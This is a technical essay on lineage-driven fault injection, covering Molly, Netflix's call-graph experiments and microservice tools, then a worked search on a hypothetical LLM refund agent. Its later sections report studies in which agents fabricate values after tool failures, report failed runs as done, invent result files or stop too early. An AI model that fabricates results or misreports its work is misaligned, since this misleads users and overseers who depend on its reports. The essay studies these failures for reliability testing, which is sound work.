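Molly found 7 bugs in 14 systems. Alvaro compared it with a version that chose faults at random under the same limits, and averaged the results over 25 repetitions. The table shows four of the seven systems with bugs.

| Program | Possible fault combinations | Runs to the bug, random | Runs to the bug, Molly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast from round 2 | 4.1 × 10⁴ | 75 | 3 |
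| Broadcast from round 5 | 2.6 × 10⁵ | 116 | 5 |
| Three-phase commit | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 41 | 55 |
| Kafka replication | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 1,183 | 38 |

Molly needed about 31 times fewer runs than random choice to find the Kafka bug. On three-phase commit, a protocol for agreeing whether to complete a transaction, random choice was faster, taking only 41 runs on average. A few percent of the random fault sets must therefore break the protocol, and working backwards helps little when harmful sets are that common.

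These results don't show that Molly can find unknown bugs in working software. Three of the seven buggy systems were broadcast protocols from the match, three were commit protocols with known weaknesses, and Jepsen's creator had already found the Kafka bug. Alvaro reproduced it on an 18-line model of Kafka, and when he wrote the model he already suspected that the problem lay between replication and ZooKeeper. The experiment shows that a program can retrace an expert's reasoning once somebody has modelled the relevant parts.

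For the other seven systems, Molly certified that no permitted fault set could break the outcome check for the given inputs and number of steps. Random testing can't guarantee this without trying every combination of faults. For Flux, a protocol that keeps two copies of a data-processing system in agreement, Molly needed 187 runs to rule out 6 × 10⁷⁶ combinations. The guarantee holds because a harmful fault set must break every support in the original run, and Molly tests all the permitted sets that do.

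Lineage is harder to trace for steps triggered by the absence of an event, such as a retry after a missing acknowledgement. Molly's cautious setting treats any earlier event that might have affected the missing one as a possible cause. This adds unnecessary runs, but the guarantee depends on it. A simpler setting ignores absences and may overlook bugs.

A certificate also leaves out much that happens in real networks. Molly's simulation delivers messages in a fixed order, so it can miss bugs caused by messages that are reordered or delayed rather than lost. It also never restarts crashed nodes. The certificate for Paxos, a protocol for reaching agreement, covers whether nodes can reach conflicting decisions but not whether they always reach a decision. The guarantee also assumes that the same faults always lead to the same result, which is false for a language-model agent.

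### Netflix and the missing fallbacks

Netflix couldn't rewrite its services in Dedalus, and it didn't have the source code of some partners' applications. Alvaro and colleagues therefore replaced detailed lineage with call graphs, which Netflix already recorded. A call graph shows which services helped answer a user's request and which service called which.

An ordinary call graph doesn't show redundancy. If the ratings service answers, the graph omits the fallback that would have supplied default ratings. Alvaro and colleagues solved this by learning fallbacks from experiments in which users' requests still succeeded. After each one, they added the new call graph to their model as another way to fulfill the request.

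Cui, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback-based, Automated Failure Testing of Microservice-based Applications*, illustrate this with a request that uses four services: API, Review, Rating and PlayList. The first run gives a single clause, so the minimal fault sets are the four services on their own. The tester then disables Rating, and the request still succeeds because Review fetches the rating from a cache. The formula becomes

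$$(\text{API}\lor\text{Review}\lor\text{Rating}\lor\text{PlayList})\land(\text{API}\lor\text{Review}\lor\text{Cache}\lor\text{PlayList}).$$

The minimal sets are now API, Review and PlayList, each on its own, and Rating together with the cache. In one step, the tester has found a fallback and a new combination to test.

Molly also needs to rerun the same request under different faults. Netflix had no full-scale test environment, and replaying recorded requests on the live system could have changed users' data. Alvaro and colleagues treated requests from different users as repeats if the requests used the same set of services. The researchers could only know that set after processing a request, so they trained a classifier to predict it from details such as the web address and device type. The fault injector then applied the planned faults to a small share of matching requests.

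Success was also hard to define, since some Netflix services returned a success status code along with an error that the user could see. Alvaro and colleagues instead used reports from users' devices, which showed whether the user had seen an error. Some faults stopped the devices from reporting, so the team counted a missing report as a failure. To filter out false alarms, the team ran each experiment on several requests and applied its 75% failure threshold to them.

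### What 200 experiments covered

The main case was App Boot, the request that starts the Netflix application and loads the first list of videos. Without injected faults, most of the data came from caches. When the team disabled the cache that held the finished list, the application still started, and the new call graph showed another service assembling the list from several sources. After that, the search disabled that cache only together with some part of the new branch.

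The search ran about 200 experiments and found 11 critical failures that could stop users from streaming. Several of them required a combination of faults. Alvaro and Andrus's early slides, *monkeys in lab coats*, list 6 critical bugs. The slides also list about 100 services, which explains the estimate of 2¹⁰⁰ possible experiments.

That figure makes the saving look larger than it is, because nearly all of those combinations disable dozens of services at once. Testing each of the 100 services alone and in every pair would take 5,050 experiments, so 200 is still a large reduction. Alvaro and colleagues did not run random or expert-chosen faults on App Boot for comparison. But unlike Molly's test cases, App Boot was a live service, and the failures were new.

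Adding every surviving call graph to one formula can make the search miss bugs, because a fallback may be available only after certain faults. In the replicated write, the client sends the record again when both messages are lost. If the tester added the resent messages to the original formula, every minimal fault set would include a forbidden message loss, except a crash of both replicas, which the failure specification also forbids. The search would stop and miss the bug, because the client doesn't send the record again when A acknowledges it and then crashes. Molly's completeness proof avoids this problem by relying on tests of every permitted fault set that breaks the supports of the original run. Netflix's shared model could miss such a case if it limited the size of fault sets.

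The 75% rule can also let weak fallbacks into the model. If a fallback fails 60% of the time, the model may still include it as if it were reliable, because some requests survive. Alvaro and Tymon acknowledge the underlying shortcoming of the method, which assumes that a success under certain faults will repeat. They suggest that future models of redundancy use probabilities.

### Fewer candidates, faster solving

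Later tools for microservices, applications made up of many small services, mostly try to reduce the number of experiments or the time needed to choose them. Cui and colleagues built a tool called IntelliFT, which adds two rules for skipping tests:

- If an error passes unchanged from Rating through Review to API, the tester doesn't inject the same error into Review or API. Their callers have already received that error and failed to handle it.
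- If a fault set has broken a request, the tester skips larger sets that contain it.

These rules reduced the average number of injections on a public train-ticket application from 321 to 39, mostly because of the rule about errors that spread. The application had little fault handling, so Cui and colleagues added recovery code to some randomly chosen calls. They don't report whether the 39 injections found every failure that the 321 had found.

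Finding the hitting sets can itself take a long time. *FastFI* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a request with four alternative paths of 30 calls each, for which a standard solver took more than 164,661 seconds, or over 45 hours. If the paths share no calls, each minimal hitting set contains one call from each path, so there are 30⁴ = 810,000 of them. A faster solver can list these sets sooner, but there would still be too many to test.

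Most requests are much simpler. In an hour of records from Alibaba, 83% involved ten calls or fewer. FastFI uses a solver designed for formulas of this type and adjusts the maximum size of a fault set as results come in. A fixed maximum can miss harmful combinations if it is too low and waste experiments if it is too high. Across four benchmark applications, FastFI reduced total fault injection time by an average of 76% compared with earlier tools.

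Tan, Wang and colleagues also show why such benchmarks are a limited test of the method. They tested three kinds of request in Online Boutique, a demonstration shop, by making one call at a time return an error. The request failed in 17 of 19 cases because the shop had almost no fallbacks. A system without redundancy breaks under single faults, so the tester has no reason to work out combinations of faults.

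The same result is weak evidence against Alvaro and Tymon's suggestion that injecting only delays, at the boundaries between components, could address most bugs in fault handling. They reason that unit tests can adequately cover explicit errors and corrupted responses, but the faults that broke Online Boutique were explicit errors. Online Boutique is a demonstration shop and hardly representative of a large company's software, but a tester can't assume that somebody has already tested the simple cases.

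### Testing every combination

Filibuster, a tool by Christopher Meiklejohn, does not use a model of redundancy. *Distributed Execution Indexing* (2022) explains that this kind of testing starts with an ordinary test that passes. It then repeats the test with one or more calls between services failing, until it has tried every fault and combination of faults. It can therefore find a fallback that works after one fault but not after another, if the tester can complete all the runs.

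*Dynamic Reduction* (Meiklejohn, 2021) reduces the number of tests needed by using the fact that services hide their internal workings from each other. If two faults inside the review service lead to the same response, the API can't distinguish them, so it only needs to be tested against one. The more often different faults lead to the same response, the fewer tests are needed. Meiklejohn's dissertation (2024) reports that the approach found previously unknown bugs in the application of one of the largest food delivery services in the United States.

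Filibuster injects faults inside the services. *Automated Network-Level Fault Injection Testing of Microservice Architectures* (2026) presents a method that injects them in the network, so it can be used on a wider range of systems.

### Faults that begin partway through a request

The Netflix model has one variable per service, so it treats a service as either working or broken for the whole request. *3MileBeach* (Zhang, Ferydouni and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a bug that a search based on this model can't find. An online shop calls its card service twice, once to validate the customer's card and once to charge it. The programmer assumed that if the first call succeeds, the second will too.

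If the card service is down throughout, validation fails and the shop handles the error correctly. The bug appears only when the service fails after validating the card. The customer then sees an unintelligible error, doesn't know whether the payment went through, and may pay twice.

Their tool, 3MileBeach, can start a fault partway through a request. It divides time by the messages that services send and receive, since a caller can't distinguish two crashes that occur between the same two messages. For two calls to the card service, this gives four intervals in which a crash may matter:

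| When the card service crashes | What the shop experiences |
|---|---|
| Before the validation request | Validation fails |
| Between the validation request and its response | Validation fails |
| Between the validation response and the charge request | Validation succeeds, charge fails |
| Between the charge request and its response | Validation succeeds, outcome of the charge is uncertain |

To recognise these moments, 3MileBeach attaches a history of earlier calls to each message. The libraries that serialise messages handle this, so developers change little of their own code. The tester can then specify that the card service fails only after it has answered a validation request.

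Lineage-driven search can use such faults if each call has its own variable, but this adds variables and possibly many more hitting sets. The refund task needs separate variables because R1 and R2 are calls to the same payment service. A search with one variable for that service could never make R1 fail and let R2 succeed, so it would never show that R2 is a fallback for R1.

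## Lineage of an agent's successful outcome

The refund task is small enough that we can work through a whole lineage search by hand. We assume for now that the same faults always lead to the same run, and that the agent has only three fallbacks: the mailbox (M) for the orders service (O), a second refund request (R2) for the first (R1), and a ticket comment (T) for the email (E). It has no fallback for the policy document (P).

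### Eleven fault sets instead of 127

The undisturbed run calls O, P, R1 and E and succeeds, so these four calls form the first support. To prevent this success, the tester has to fault at least one of them, which gives the clause

$$O\lor P\lor R_1\lor E.$$

The smallest fault sets that satisfy it are the four single faults. The agent fails without P. It survives the other three by using a fallback, and each of those runs adds a support. A fault set now has to satisfy four clauses:

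$$(O\lor P\lor R_1\lor E)\land(M\lor P\lor R_1\lor E)\land(O\lor P\lor R_2\lor E)\land(O\lor P\lor R_1\lor T)$$

Since P alone breaks the run, the tester can skip larger sets that contain it. The six remaining minimal sets are all pairs. For example, {O, R1} qualifies because O is in the first, third and fourth clauses and R1 is in the second. {O, R2} doesn't qualify because neither fault is in the second clause.

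| Round | Faults | Result | Successful calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | O | Survives | M, P, R1, E |
| 1 | P | Fails | |
| 1 | R1 | Survives | O, P, R2, E |
| 1 | E | Survives | O, P, R1, T |
| 2 | O, M | Fails | |
| 2 | R1, R2 | Fails | |
| 2 | E, T | Fails | |
| 2 | O, R1 | Survives | M, P, R2, E |
| 2 | O, E | Survives | M, P, R1, T |
| 2 | R1, E | Survives | O, P, R2, T |
| 3 | O, R1, E | Survives | M, P, R2, T |

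The second round adds three clauses:

$$(M\lor P\lor R_2\lor E)\land(M\lor P\lor R_1\lor T)\land(O\lor P\lor R_2\lor T)$$

{O, R1, E} is the only fault set that satisfies all seven clauses without containing a set that has already broken the run. The agent survives these faults by using all three fallbacks, which adds an eighth clause, (M ∨ P ∨ R2 ∨ T). The search then ends, because every fault set that satisfies all eight clauses contains P, {O, M}, {R1, R2} or {E, T}, each of which has already broken the run.

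From these 11 results, the tester can infer the outcome of all 127 fault sets. The agent survives 26 of them, because a fault at a call the agent never makes has no effect. For instance, {M, R1} produces the same run as R1 alone. The other 101 each contain one of the four breaking sets, so the tester counts them as failures, assuming that an additional fault never makes a failing run succeed.

The fuzzer guided by transitions between tools needed 13 fault sets for the same task. The lineage search skips three of the fuzzer's pairs, {O, P}, {P, R1} and {P, E}, and adds the triple, which tests all three fallbacks together. It therefore runs only slightly fewer fault sets here, but it also gives the tester a reason to stop.

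With 32 runs for each of the 11 fault sets and 32 undisturbed runs, the search takes 384 runs instead of 4,096 and costs about $1,900 to $5,800. But a wrong result does more harm in a search than in an exhaustive test, because each result determines what the tester tries next. If O looked harmful by chance, the tester would skip every larger set containing O, including {O, M}, and conclude that the orders service has no fallback.

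### When the agent reports a false success

A false success also distorts the search, because it adds a false support. Suppose O and M both fail, and the agent makes up the amount, issues a refund and emails the customer. The original outcome check passes this run because it ignores amounts. The tester then records {P, R1, E} as a support, concludes that the agent doesn't need the order, and drops {O, M} from the list of breaking sets.

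Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, measured how often agents invent answers in this way. They gave four agents 30 multi-step tasks that used real files, databases and a local web server. Every task had a known correct answer and a planned alternative route. They injected nine types of fault, which produced 2,100 faulted runs. They classified each final answer as correct, fabricated (a wrong or unsupported value presented as fact) or an honest failure. The table shows six of the nine fault types.

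| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

The agents fabricated an answer in 17.3% of faulted runs overall, with rates from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered to give a correct answer almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 (62.9% against 67.6%) but fabricated more than three times as often.

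The main cause was that agents accepted damaged data when they first saw it. When Kaynar and colleagues kept the fault point the same and changed only what the tool returned, agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs where it returned misleading partial data, 19.8% where it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% where it explicitly refused.

The divide was sharper in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026), which asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values that only one tool could supply and made that tool return nothing usable. With the prompt designed to resemble a deployed system's, the model never answered dishonestly after an explicit error. When the tool reported success but had blanked out the value, 45.3% of answers were dishonest, meaning that the model asserted a value or invented a reason for withholding it.

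Explicit errors led to fabrication in only one of the two studies, which may be because the studies used different tasks as well as different models. An agent with a single source has nothing to work with after an error, but an agent in a multi-step task may have other data from which to build a wrong answer. The refund task is closer to the multi-step case, so limiting the faults to explicit errors wouldn't remove the problem.

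The agent's closing message doesn't establish whether a run succeeded. *Experience Rot* (2026) studied agents with out-of-date experience of their tools, and in one set of experiments 347 of 348 failed runs ended with the agent reporting the task as done. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that coding agents fabricated success in 26% of failed runs, starting at the point where the agent could no longer recover.

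The outcome check should therefore compare the payment records with the true order. Grading against known answers is also more consistent than judging behaviour. In a test by Kaynar and colleagues, two language models agreed on 94% of runs when comparing answers with the truth, but on only 67% when classifying what the agent had done.

If the policy document is unavailable, the agent might still issue the refund, with the right amount and a notice to the customer. A check of the records alone would pass this run and make the policy document look unnecessary. If following the policy is part of the task, the outcome check has to include that requirement before the search begins.

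### Reading dependence from a trajectory

A support should contain the steps that the success depended on. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, reports that an ordinary log can record which items a step used and produced, but not whether the step would have turned out differently without one of those items. To find that out, testers have to replay the run, remove the item, inject a fault, or track the flow of information. The survey therefore advises them to spend money on the ability to replay runs rather than on more detailed logs. The agent's own explanation is weak evidence, because a model may cite a passage it didn't use or act on one it never mentions.

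The cautious choice is to assume that each step depended on everything before it, since all of it was in the model's input. Zhao (2026) points out in *GRADE* that such a record contains no information beyond the length of the run, because *n* steps always give *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links. The lineage search would then treat every call in a successful run as part of the support, which is safe but can leave many faults to test.

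Suppose the refund agent also makes an unnecessary call, C, to look up the customer's profile. Disabling C alone does no harm. But the runs that revealed the fallbacks M, R2 and T also contain C, so the solver proposes C again in combination with O, R1 and E. This increases the search from 11 fault sets to 19. The tester can reduce that to 12 by keeping C disabled in later tests of the fallbacks. Without this change, a second unnecessary call would increase the search to 35 sets.

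The opposite choice is to follow only the data. To trace untrusted data into tool calls, *Agent-Sentry* (2026) links two calls when a value returned by one becomes an argument of the other. In the refund run, the order number and the amount pass from O to R1. But the policy only determines whether the agent should issue the refund, and none of its text needs to appear in an argument. The support would shrink to {O, R1, E}, and the search would miss P, the only single fault that breaks the run.

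The tool in *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) looks for both kinds of influence. It first checks whether a call's arguments resemble the source in wording or meaning. If they don't, it assesses whether the agent would still have made the call with neutral text in place of the source. On 400 scenarios, the tool found 93.5% of the flows from untrusted sources to sensitive calls, and 92.1% of its reports were correct. In a lineage search, a false link would add tests, while a missing link could hide a harmful fault.

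Plausible links between an agent's steps may still be weak evidence that one step depended on another. Zhao reconstructed links from six collections of agent runs, mostly by finding steps that touched the same file or database record. A simple model used four summaries of these links to predict which runs would fail. It did no better than when Zhao rewired the links at random, keeping the number of earlier steps each step was linked to. This evidence is narrow because two of the summaries couldn't change under the rewiring and the test didn't involve choosing faults.

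Another possible source of lineage is the model's internal activations. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) describes a simple classifier trained to recover links between tool calls from the activations of the open model Qwen3-32B. It scored about 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used text overlap, tool names and the order of calls instead scored 0.83, so the activations add only a little information.

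A tester who can inject faults doesn't need a perfect record of dependence, because disabling a call shows whether the agent can succeed without it. The tester can treat the whole run as the first support, then fault each call on its own to see which ones matter. For a run of 20 calls, this first round takes 640 faulted runs and costs $3,200 to $9,600, before the tester tries any pairs of faults.

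### Fallbacks that come and go

The search also assumes that the tester can discover every fallback and that the agent will use it again, but agents sometimes invent new ones. Kaynar and colleagues normally prevented agents from repairing file permissions. When they lifted this restriction on 24 tasks, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers after a permission fault rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%. Whether a fault breaks an agent can therefore depend on what the agent can work out and what the test environment lets it do.

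When O and M both fail, the refund agent might improvise by asking the customer for a copy of the receipt. If it does this consistently, the search handles it well, because the run adds a new support. If it does this in only three of 32 runs, {O, M} still looks harmful, and the tester has to decide whether to add a fallback that rarely appears.

Agents also often fail to use an available fallback. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists every valid sequence of tools for each of its 400 benchmark tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks without faults, but only 27% when a tool failed permanently with an explicit error. A quarter of the tasks had no fallback, so the agent could succeed under the fault only by stopping gracefully. These figures imply that it completed at most 36% of the other 300 tasks under the fault, compared with at least 69% without faults.

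A prompt that prepared the model for tool failures raised the figure from 27% to 39.5%. A list of fallbacks therefore applies to one combination of model, prompt and tools, and the tester needs to check it again when any of them changes.

### Supports with a probability

An agent might not use a fallback, so a support gives it only some chance of success. Suppose the refund agent succeeds in 90% of undisturbed runs, and each of its three fallbacks works 85% of the time, independently of the others. The table gives the resulting success rates and the number of runs per condition needed to detect the drop in success rate with 80% power. The last column shows how often a comparison with 32 runs per condition would detect the drop.

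| Faults | Success rate | Runs needed | Detected with 32 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of O, R1 and E | 76.5% | 119 | 30% |
| Two of them | 65.0% | 43 | 67% |
| All three | 55.3% | 25 | 89% |

The search would usually pass the single faults, get mixed results on the pairs, and flag the triple if it got that far. The tester might then look for a special interaction among the three faults, when the agent failed simply because it needed three imperfect fallbacks at once.

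Even if all 32 runs with a fault set succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 9%, at 95% confidence, so this doesn't prove that the fault set is safe.

Estimating a probability for each fallback, as Alvaro and Tymon suggested for ordinary software, suits agents better. The closest example for agents is *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). It keeps a map of alternative tools and uses recorded runs to estimate how often the agent recovers from each type of error in each tool, and how often it recovers by switching from one tool to another. Each estimate is a beta distribution, which also shows how uncertain the estimate is. With a uniform prior, for example, 17 recoveries in 20 runs give a mean of 82%, with a 95% range of roughly 64% to 95%.

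Chen and colleagues gave this information to the agent to help it recover. With it, a small model with four billion parameters completed 36.9% of 402 customer-service tasks under faults, up from 20.1%. They did not use the estimates to choose which faults to inject, but a tester could, for example by targeting fallbacks that look weak or have few observations. The estimates describe how often whole runs recovered after an error, not the chance that a particular retry or switch will work, so a tester would still have to inject the fault to confirm a suspected weakness.

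The tester can also rank fault sets by how likely they are in practice. Suppose the orders service fails in 2% of runs and the mailbox in 1%, independently. Both then fail in one run out of 5,000. Suppose the first refund request also fails in 1% of runs, but the second fails half the time when the first has failed, because both go to the same payment service. {R1, R2} then occurs in one run out of 200, 25 times as often as {O, M}, so it is the better pair to test first. Errors also do less harm in ranking than in solving the clauses strictly, since a wrong probability only delays a test, whereas a false support can remove it from the search.

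### Attempts on agents so far

No published work appears to have run a lineage-driven search on a language-model agent. Xu and *When Messages Go Wrong* both cite the method as background but choose their faults in other ways.

Jarmak comes closest, by applying the reasoning by hand to the software that runs an agent. Her example outcome is that a support ticket exists exactly once. That outcome depends on sending the request, creating the ticket and storing a record of completion, and she places her protocol's interruption points around these three events. She says she borrows the method's direction of reasoning but not its tools.

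In a related demonstration, Jarmak stopped a simple program after it had asked for a code change to be merged but before it had recorded the request. After restarting, the program made the request again and reported success. A guarded version made one request, then alerted a person and marked the task as failed. Jarmak doesn't compare this way of choosing faults with any other.

Some of the necessary software already exists. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that records agents' messages, tool calls and model calls, and can inject faults at the same points. A tester can compare a normal run with one that has injected faults, but has to choose which faults to inject.

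They tried the tool on ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together, running each task five times under each condition. Delaying one message by a second lengthened the run by 59 seconds on average, but the median increase was only 6.6 seconds. Ordinary variation between runs may account for much of that gap. A lineage search built on such a tool would face the same difficulty, because a call that appears only in the faulted run could be a fallback or a route the agent sometimes takes anyway. The tester would need several runs without faults to tell the two apart.

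## The failure model and what makes a fault fair

The lineage search of the refund task found four fault sets that break the agent: {P}, {O, M}, {R1, R2} and {E, T}. Each removes every known way of completing some step, so a flawless agent couldn't have completed the refund either. A tester looking for weaknesses in the agent needs fault sets it could have survived.

### Why a search needs limits

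A tester allowed to inject any number of faults can always make an agent fail, for example by disabling every tool. A failure that no agent could have avoided doesn't distinguish a good agent from a bad one. A search that treats every failure as a discovery therefore needs a failure model, an agreed list of permitted faults with limits on their number, timing and severity. Molly's failure specification is one example.

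This argument shows that limits are necessary, but not which ones. Limiting the number of faults isn't enough, because the single fault P makes the refund impossible. A limit of two faults per run would still allow all four breaking sets, and it would exclude eight sets of three faults, including {O, R1, E}, that leave a way to complete the task.

An unavoidable failure can still reveal something about the agent. With O and M both down, one agent might tell the customer that it can't find the order, while another makes up an amount and pays it. The two look alike only if the outcome check tests nothing except whether the correct refund was completed.

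A fair fault has to meet four separate conditions:

- The fault is realistic, meaning that it could plausibly occur where the agent will work and would last about as long there.
- The task stays solvable, meaning that some reasonable course of action open to the agent still reaches an acceptable outcome.
- The agent could have noticed the problem before acting on it.
- The failure is attributable to the agent, and not to chance, a broken test or other software.

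### Realistic faults

A brief timeout at R1 is a hard case for the first condition. Such timeouts are common in online services, but they hardly appear in the most careful attempt to measure which tool faults occur. Iannillo and colleagues based the proportions in their fault mix on 13,824 failures reported in public MCP projects. Only 0.75% of these were transient, and 91.3% were permanent, meaning that they recurred until somebody fixed them. People rarely report a timeout that has gone away, so the researchers describe their mix as a stress profile.

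If the refund agent hits a permanent error at R1, R2 fails too, because both requests go to the same payment service. Even if this mix closely follows real reports, a tester who drew faults from it would mostly test {R1, R2}, which is unfair because the agent can't survive it. The tester would seldom find out whether the agent retries sensibly after a brief error.

In *AgentFaultBench*, Sachin Gupta (2026) takes the types of error from documentation instead. His agents file incident reports in a real installation of GitLab, a platform for software projects, whose manual describes refused permissions, rate limits and temporary overload. He set the timing and frequency of these errors himself, with no basis in the manual. The tests are still adequate for finding weaknesses, since a rare fault can be realistic, but they can't show how often an agent would fail in service.

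### Solvable tasks and honest failure

Whether {O, M} leaves the refund task solvable depends on what counts as an acceptable outcome. For each of the four breaking sets, the agent can still do something sensible:

| Faults | Best outcome still open to the agent |
|---|---|
| P | No refund, and a request for a person to decide |
| O, M | No refund, and a message that it could not find the order |
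| R1, R2 | No refund, and a message that the payment failed |
| E, T | A refund, and a closing report that the customer has not been told |

The original outcome check counts all four of these as failures. But a check that accepted an honest report of failure in every run would let the agent pass by giving up at the first error. The tester should accept one only when the faults have made the full outcome impossible.

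Sachin Gupta's main experiment shows that agents can give up too early. When an agent tried to finish with steps missing, it received either a neutral prompt to continue or advice that listed the missing steps and ended, "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete." GPT-4o mini completed 142 of 216 runs with the neutral prompt and 124 with the advice. In all 20 cases where only the neutral prompt led to success, the fault was a rate limit of one or five seconds, and the advised agent made no further tool calls and reported that it couldn't finish. The experiment doesn't isolate which part of the advice caused this, and two other models showed no clear effect.

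The opposite error occurs when an agent should stop. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, gave a coding agent six tasks that needed data from a service that refused access. With Qwen3-32B as its model, the agent reported the problem in half of the runs and wrote a result file in the other half, though it had to invent the contents. When a note told the model to inform the user, it reported the problem every time. These proportions are rough because there were only six tasks, but a check that looked only for a result file would have scored the runs with invented results higher.

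In Bench2Robust, Chen and colleagues decide in advance what each run should require of the agent. In the first scenario, the original tool remains usable and retrying can work. In the second, the agent must switch to an equivalent tool. In the third, they block every route, so the agent should hand the task to a person. They use the third scenario only for training, because the benchmarks they build on give no credit for stopping correctly. They did not add a reward for stopping because it might teach agents to stop too soon.

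Bench2Robust also limits bad luck by injecting at most five random faults per run, and at most two in a row on the same tool, so a third attempt at an unblocked tool always goes through. In the fault protocol of Kaynar and colleagues, by contrast, a timeout clears on each retry with probability one half. If the retries are independent, an agent that retries three times still fails one time in eight, although it did nothing wrong. Even with Bench2Robust's limits, faults lowered the success rate in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 percentage points.

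Some benchmarks label individual faults rather than the solvability of the whole task. ReliabilityBench, by Aayush Gupta, marks a fault as recoverable if a retry can succeed. It counts stale data as unrecoverable, but a refund agent with a stale order record could still find the right amount in the mailbox. It identifies rate limits as the most harmful fault type. Agents passed 93.75% of runs with rate limits and 98.75% with timeouts. With 80 runs per type, the difference is four runs (75 against 79), which could easily be chance.

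Iannillo and colleagues report much larger damage, with the average task-completion score falling from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. But each task used a single server, and most faults were permanent, so in some runs the agent may have had no way left to complete the task. Even a better agent might have been unable to avoid part of the 60% drop.

### Evidence before the first use

An agent can't correct for a false tool result unless something it can read contradicts that result. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes this condition measurable by specifying, for each injected falsehood, what evidence would refute it, when that evidence reaches the agent, and when the agent first uses the falsehood in a message or tool call.

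One of their four faults affects airline bookings. The agent asks a tool to change a reservation, the tool reports success, and the reservation stays as it was. Reading the reservation again would expose the problem. In 101 of 141 runs, the agent relied on the false confirmation:

| When the agent read the unchanged reservation | Runs that relied on the false confirmation |
|---|---|
| Before first using the false fact | 17 |
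| Only afterwards | 27 |
| Never | 57 |

The count of 101 alone would combine agents that ignored evidence with agents that never looked for it. When agents read the reservation depended strongly on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna read it in time in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not read it again in any of its 30 runs.

He and colleagues therefore separate what a case allows from what happens in a run. They admit a case only if they have recorded a legal series of steps, with the same fault and permissions, that reveals the evidence before the first use. This is the right version of the condition because, if it required the agent to have seen the evidence, DeepSeek-V4-Pro could never have failed unfavourably on this fault, even though it relied on the false confirmation every time.

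The tools' design can also affect whether an agent checks. When He and colleagues removed a cue to read the reservation back, the number of runs in which the agent had evidence in time fell from 54 of 115 to none, and the number in which it relied on the false confirmation rose from 76 to all 115. The agent could still have obtained the evidence with one call. Before blaming an agent for not checking, a tester should therefore make sure that the task gives it some reason to check.

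The stale order record is a hard case of this kind. Suppose a message in the mailbox mentions the earlier refund that the record omits. The agent could have searched the mailbox, so the case might meet the requirement set by He and colleagues. But the order looks normal, and few careful people would search further. The test becomes much fairer if the policy document tells the agent to subtract earlier refunds, because the agent then knows it needs this information.

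Evidence can also arrive too late for a careful agent to use. In Li's simulation, a delayed request took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it. An agent that checked for its effect immediately would find nothing, retry and duplicate the action. This fault is fair only if the agent can learn that requests may arrive late, or can send both requests with the same idempotency key.

Agents don't always use the evidence available to them. In another of the four faults, the tool moved a return flight's date to before the outbound flight and gave both dates in the same result. All 149 runs relied on the impossible date. These are strong candidates for fair failures because the agents didn't need another call to see the contradiction.

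### Failures that belong to the agent

To tell which failures a fault caused, a tester first needs runs without faults. In AgentFaultBench, GPT-4.1 with the neutral prompt produced the right files in all 32 completed fault-free runs but met every requirement in only 17. In the other 15, it skipped required reading and checking, and its final answer had the wrong format. A tester without these runs might have blamed the same omissions on an injected fault. He et al. avoid this mistake by testing an agent on a fault only after it has solved the task without one.

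The test infrastructure can also fail, as it did in 61 of the 1,944 runs in Sachin Gupta's main experiment. Gupta treated the outcomes of those runs as unknown and calculated how much they could change the results. Advice appeared to raise GPT-4.1's success rate by about one percentage point, but depending on how the interrupted runs would have ended, the change could have been anywhere from −4.6 to +11.1 points.

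A scheduled fault may also never reach the agent. Iannillo and colleagues ran 450 runs with scheduled faults, and in 55 of them no fault fired, in some cases because the model answered from memory without calling a tool. They compared each of the 450 runs with a run through the same injector with faults switched off, which rules out harm from the injector itself.

These controls are important for the comparison of gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. Under faults, the larger model completed 91.1% of its runs and the smaller one 95.6%. The larger model also completed fewer runs without faults, which accounts for about half of the gap. The remaining 2.2 points could be chance (95% interval −3.0 to 7.5). The two models kept nearly the same share of their fault-free scores, but that estimate is also imprecise. The study provides no evidence that the larger model tolerates faults better, though a moderate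 advantage is still possible. Both models come from one family and scored about equally on these tasks without faults, so the result is weak evidence about today's strongest models.

The larger model also encountered more faults, an average of 4.6 per run against 3.9. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) requires a fault schedule fixed by the task, the tool and the position of the call, so that the same faults recur under each condition. But even a fixed schedule doesn't expose two agents to faults equally if one makes more calls.

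The hardest part of attributing a failure is deciding where the agent ends and the surrounding software begins. Woo and colleagues studied how that software presents an error to the model, in two controlled experiments with 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. They added a note stating the right next action, such as repeating the call or informing the user, and varied where it appeared. For errors that no further call could fix, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases when it received the ordinary error without the note. When the software deleted the failed call and appended the note to the user's earlier message, the model stopped in only 2% of cases. It stopped every time when the note was in a new message after the failed call.

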